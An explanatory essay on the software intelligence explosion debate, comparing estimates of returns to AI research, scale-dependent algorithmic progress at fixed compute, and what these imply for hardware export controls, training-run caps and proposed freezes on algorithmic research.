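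Figures in a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* show how much this choice matters. On a natural-log scale, algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year (threefold), compute by 1.3 and labour by 0.85. Compute has a weight of about two thirds in producing progress, so total research input grew by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. If compute is fixed and only labour grows, the returns fall to a third of that, about 0.32, and there is no explosion.

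Ho proposes two corrections to estimates of this kind, with opposite effects. He now thinks that software progress is about 10-fold a year rather than threefold, though his 80 per cent range runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. He expects the faster rate to raise the returns several-fold, but in the calculation above it only about doubles them, to 2.0 if both inputs can grow and 0.67 if only labour can. The 2.0 would apply if every algorithmic improvement allowed proportionally more useful experiments, as Davidson suggests. The same rate of past progress can therefore imply an explosion or rule one out, depending on whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed for useful experiments.

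Ho's other correction lowers the returns. Existing models attribute progress to research effort and experiments, but some of it may have come from using a few scale-dependent methods in larger training runs. Adding researchers could not reproduce that part if compute stayed fixed. He considers the net effect of the two corrections unclear.

### Past progress at a fixed level of compute

In the scale-dependence article from Forethought, Tillman uses figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much slower progress would have been without larger training runs. With compute growing as it did, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months.

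*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which presents the earlier version, attributes 91 per cent of the gains at 2025 compute levels to scale-dependent changes. One commentator concluded that a software-only explosion was unlikely or would at least be slow.

The current version has lower totals, but Tillman's contrast still holds. Over the same eight years, its fitted curves imply a gain of about 7,100-fold at 10²³ FLOP (a doubling time of 7.5 months) and 160-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP (13 months).

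However, the contrast does not measure the effect of freezing compute at today's level. The larger figure is the gain of 2025 methods over LSTMs at 2025 compute. If developers had already had that much compute in 2017 and had never increased it, they would have made the same gain. The doubling times of 7 and 13 months differ because they were calculated at different levels of compute, and Tillman acknowledges that another level would give another doubling time.

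Both figures also depend heavily on the switch to the Transformer, as Tillman notes for the 13-month estimate. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues treat as scale-independent gave only a 2.6-fold gain, equivalent to one doubling every four to six years, but that excludes better training data. The experiment that combined recipes and texts from 2019 to 2025 covered improvements in both, using no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain was 1.57-fold a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. This is probably the best guide to ordinary progress at a low, fixed level of compute, although it misses improvements that matter only in large models.

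A slower starting pace makes an explosion harder to reach. Davidson defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That takes 16.6 doublings, or one every 22 days. The table shows how much each starting pace would have to speed up, and the value ρ must exceed for the formula's ceiling to allow it.

| Measure of today's pace | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | ρ must be above |
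|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess for all software progress | 3.6 months | 5 | −0.43 |
| Tillman's figure with growing compute | 7 months | 10 | −0.30 |
| Tillman's figure at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 13 months | 18 | −0.24 |
| Recipes and texts at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 18 months | 25 | −0.21 |

Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, allows the necessary speed-up in every row, while the manufacturing value of −0.4 allows it only in the first. But the ceiling is calculated with unlimited research labour and without accounting for the fact that new ideas tend to become harder to find, so a speed-up below the ceiling may still be out of reach.

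Davidson puts the chance of such an explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. Ho gives about 15 per cent for a similar event, five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Their estimates overlap, although Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and Davidson doubts that they will limit progress early.

### Why scale dependence could also raise expectations

Tillman thinks scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of algorithmic progress. Progress could be slower than expected because past progress at fixed compute was slower than the usual estimates suggest, and the future may resemble the past. It could also be faster, because each level of compute may make a different set of useful methods available. Researchers have had years to search for methods that work at 10²⁰ FLOP, but nobody has searched at 10³⁰ FLOP. If compute stopped growing only after reaching a much higher level, automated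 researchers might find many large gains that were never available before.

The formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which relates capability to the logarithm of compute F, shows part of this effect. At a fixed F, a new method raises capability by

(k_new − k_old) × ln(F) + (b_new − b_old)

If the method changes only b, the improvement is the same at any level of compute F. If it makes the line steeper, the improvement grows with F, so the method would help more if compute stopped growing at 10³² FLOP than at 10²⁷ FLOP.

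This formula describes the value of a method already found. It gives no reason to expect more such methods at higher compute, and Tillman supports that idea only with analogies. One is that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet humans can do many things that no other primate can.

Ho describes several ways automated researchers might overcome the limit on training compute. They could look for methods that perform poorly in small models but very well in large ones, or for many methods with large gains at every scale. He suspects that both kinds are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them, but he can't rule out that far more capable researchers would succeed.

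Better data may be an easier way around the limit. Automated researchers could write better training examples or build better environments for reinforcement learning. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data quality explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. However, generating and checking data also takes compute, and the value of better data may change with scale, as the value of filtering does.

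### Hardware controls

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) is the later version of the study that Josephson co-wrote. It concludes that hardware controls slow progress but can't stop it. Developers with few chips can still find and use methods that work at small scale. Controls have more effect on methods that need large runs for testing and refinement, and Sanderson and colleagues consider these methods the most valuable.

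The researchers add that companies with a lot of compute may also be better at finding methods that work in small models, because they can test more ideas. This advantage could grow if AI systems automate the search.

Barnett is more sceptical, arguing that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also argues that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware for this research. But if the trends he measured continue, the median innovation in 2028, excluding those that need negligible compute, will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. Compute limits at that level could then slow progress.

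Barnett measures what it takes to discover a method, but controls also limit how much a developer gains from using one. A method with a p of 1.1 gives twice the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP that it gives at 10²², and one with a p of 1.33 gives about ten times the gain. A developer restricted to the smaller run would have a thousandth of the compute and would also miss that extra gain, even if it knew every method its rivals used. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

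### Caps on training runs and freezes on algorithms

A proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so they also propose banning some algorithmic research. Tillman argues that if past gains came mostly from scaling up, this rate is too high for a world with capped runs. The cap would then hold longer than its designers expect, and the research ban would be less necessary.

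If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP after about four years. At the 1.57-fold annual rate measured in small runs with newer recipes and texts, this would take about ten years. Nobody has measured the rate at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could be higher.

A single discovery could also shorten the period greatly. On the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, replacing the LSTM with the Transformer at 10²⁴ FLOP gives a gain of several thousandfold, far more than the hundredfold needed here. The cap would do little to prevent such a discovery, since most of the innovations Barnett catalogued needed experiments much smaller than the cap would allow. Tillman's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the cap would erode steadily than to forgo monitoring research for rare, large advances.

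*AI 2040*, a policy plan, would do the opposite, slowing algorithmic progress while increasing the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Tillman doubts that this would work if the important future methods are scale-dependent. A method with a p of 1.2 might have a gain of 1.3 at 10²⁶ FLOP, which researchers could mistake for the effect of better tuning, but its gain at 10³² would be about 20. Even a poor implementation would then clearly beat the older method, so researchers would need less skill to notice the improvement.

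The difficulty depends on p. If p is near 1 for most undiscovered methods, growing compute would not make them easier to notice. If p is below 1, their gains would shrink as compute grows.
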